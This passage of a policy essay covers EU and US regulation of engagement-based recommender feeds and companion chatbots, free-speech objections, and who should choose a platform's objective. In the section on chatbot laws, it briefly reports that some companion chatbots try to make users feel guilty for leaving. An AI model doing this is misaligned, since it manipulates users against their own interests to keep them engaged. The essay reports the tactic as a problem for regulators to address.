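The Commission proposed the KIDS Act in September 2026. It would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok case inspired this rule. Because of the word "solely", a platform might comply by giving a small weight to something other than engagement, much as X already combines predicted clicks with other adjustments.

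The proposal also covers companion apps and general chatbots. Galissaire explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (2026) that the proposal's design rules would apply to every user unless the company had established that the person was over 18. Adults who refused an age check would therefore get the same protections as teenagers, even if they did not want them.

The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November, would protect adults more directly. It would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, whoever runs them, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Sibony, Esposito and colleagues welcome a clarification that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision" (*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*,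 2026). Consumer law has mostly protected decisions to buy things, but with this wording a company could also break the law by unfairly influencing whether someone keeps scrolling.

The draft is narrower in other places. In its impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but according to the blog, the article on advertising doesn't contain one. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that some limits would protect only minors. The European Parliament and the member states must still approve both proposals and may change them considerably.

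### Is a ranking speech?

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power over speech, so a state that wants to regulate a ranking must first ask whether the ranking is speech.

The leading case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Texas and Florida had passed laws restricting how large platforms moderate content, because they believed the platforms discriminated against conservatives. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for fuller analysis. But the majority said that platforms make "expressive choices" when they use their own standards to decide what a feed displays and in what order, and that the First Amendment protects those choices.

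The Court expressly left aside feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without regard to any independent standard for content. Few real feeds fit this description exactly. At X, for instance, people still choose how much each predicted action counts towards a post's ranking. It is unclear whether that choice expresses anything. American courts have traditionally asked whether conduct is intended to convey a message that an audience would recognise, and few users could say what message X conveys by the weight it gives to predicted replies.

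Brown (2026) argues in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* that engagement ranking can be a form of expression, contrary to scholars who consider it only prediction. In Brown's view, a chief executive who adopts a bridging algorithm to reduce polarization is expressing a view about democracy, even though the algorithm works by predicting approval. Brown also imagines a newspaper editor who publishes only what readers find engaging, because people who work all day deserve some fun. That policy seems as expressive as a preference for serious articles. The example shows that a company can express a view by choosing to rank by engagement, but not that every company that does so is expressing one. Some may rank by engagement only because it is profitable.

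In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech. The plaintiff's ten-year-old daughter had died after the app recommended a video of a "blackout challenge". Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post, but the court held that it did not protect TikTok's own recommendations. If other courts follow this reasoning, the platforms' argument that recommendations are their own speech will give them protection against regulation but remove some of their protection against lawsuits.

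### State laws and jury verdicts

Several states have focused on minors. A 2024 California law bars platforms from giving minors feeds personalised from their behaviour unless a parent agrees. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block that rule as a whole, because whether a personalised feed is expressive depends on how that feed works. The court did block a requirement to hide like counts by default. New York passed a similar law on feeds in 2024.

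Unlike the Texas and Florida laws, these laws restrict the use of data about behaviour, whatever the recommended posts are about. They therefore give officials less opportunity to favour a political side, which may matter to the courts.

Lawsuits pressure companies but do not prescribe an objective. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their services, in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to them as a child. The threat of more such verdicts may make companies more careful, but a jury decides whether a design injured one person and is poorly placed to judge the design's effect on public debate. Settlements can address design in more detail, though EU officials told Martin that a recent one between TikTok and Alabama did not go as deep into the recommender as their own case.

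Laws on companion chatbots mostly do not regulate the system's objective. California's, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine. An early draft would also have banned reward tactics that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that part. The enacted law would not obviously stop chatbots from trying to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye, a tactic De Freitas and colleagues recorded.

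### Free speech as a reason for regulation, and against it

People who value free speech usually say it helps them find the truth, think for themselves or govern themselves. Brown observes that each of these reasons can support regulation. If engagement ranking spreads falsehoods, weakens autonomy or damages democracy, it defeats the purpose for which society protects speech.

The argument needs evidence that ranking has these effects, and Brown acknowledges that ranking's link to polarization is hard to establish. The experiments on X support a weaker version of the argument, because they show that ranking promoted angry posts and changed some opinions, but not that it made people's beliefs less accurate overall.

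Ranking also affects speakers, who want an audience as well as permission to talk. Brown cites a finding that the top 1% of authors on Twitter received 80% of views. Making a post almost impossible to find harms its author nearly as much as deleting it, so Brown thinks such demotion needs a justification too. But no one is owed a large audience, since other people are free not to listen.

The strongest argument against regulation is that a government could misuse the power. A ministry that could require feeds to favour "accurate" or "constructive" posts would have to define those words, and could define them to suit itself. China's content rules for assistants and the American order on ideological neutrality in federal AI purchases show that governments already want to influence how assistants answer political questions. Users also have an interest in receiving information, even from a chatbot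 that has no rights of its own. In 1972 an American court recognised that citizens had an interest in hearing a Belgian Marxist to whom the government had refused a visa.

The risk of abuse depends on what kind of rule the state makes. Limiting how platforms use viewing time gives officials much less control over opinion than telling platforms which posts are true. Brown would limit states to measures such as breaking up large platforms or funding public forums with different algorithms, and would not let them choose a platform's recommender. The resulting competition would also dilute the power that republicans object to. But it may not change what platforms optimize for, because small platforms that depend on advertising would still profit from attention.

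### Firms, users, regulators or citizens?

Four groups could plausibly choose the objective, and each has had at least a partial trial.

| Who chooses | An example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | X's changes to its ranking weights in 2026 | They have the data and can correct mistakes quickly | They profit from attention and answer to their owners |
| Users | Bluesky, a social network that lets people pick from feeds built by others | People can follow their own values | Most people keep the default |
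| Regulators | The Commission's demand that TikTok rely on explicit preferences | They can overrule a profitable but harmful choice | Governments may abuse the power |
| Citizens' assemblies | An online exercise in 2023 to write rules for an assistant | Ordinary people weigh the public interest | No assembly has had binding power over a major system |

Letting users choose the objective looks best by the liberal standard, but most participants in the experiment on X had kept the default feed. Even a company that offers twenty feeds still chooses the objective for everyone who keeps the default.

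Collective votes by users have fared worse. Facebook once let users vote on changes to its policies, and the result was binding if at least 30% of them took part. In 2012, it held a vote on whether to abolish this system. Nearly nine in ten voters wanted to keep it, but only about 670,000 of Facebook's roughly one billion users had voted, less than 0.1%, and Facebook abolished the system.

A citizens' assembly avoids the problem of turnout by selecting a small group of people by lot. They hear from experts and deliberate before making recommendations. The closest trial for an assistant was in 2023, when Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a small model on the rules that won broad support. This model performed about as well as one trained on the company's own rules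 and showed less social bias in tests. The participants voted online without the long deliberation of a real assembly, and Anthropic decided how to use their votes in training. The company still writes the constitution for the Claude models it sells.

Several groups could share the choice of objective. A law could forbid a few harmful practices, an assembly could recommend a default within those limits, and users could switch to a different objective. Firms would still do the engineering, and the public would have a say over the default. This arrangement would not settle Lazar's question of which democracy should decide for a global platform.

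An assembly would also need to know how different objectives affect people, and companies hold most of that evidence. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act opens up some of it by letting approved researchers request internal data to study risks such as harm to civic discourse. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Once ChatGPT's new duties begin, researchers will be able to make similar requests to OpenAI.
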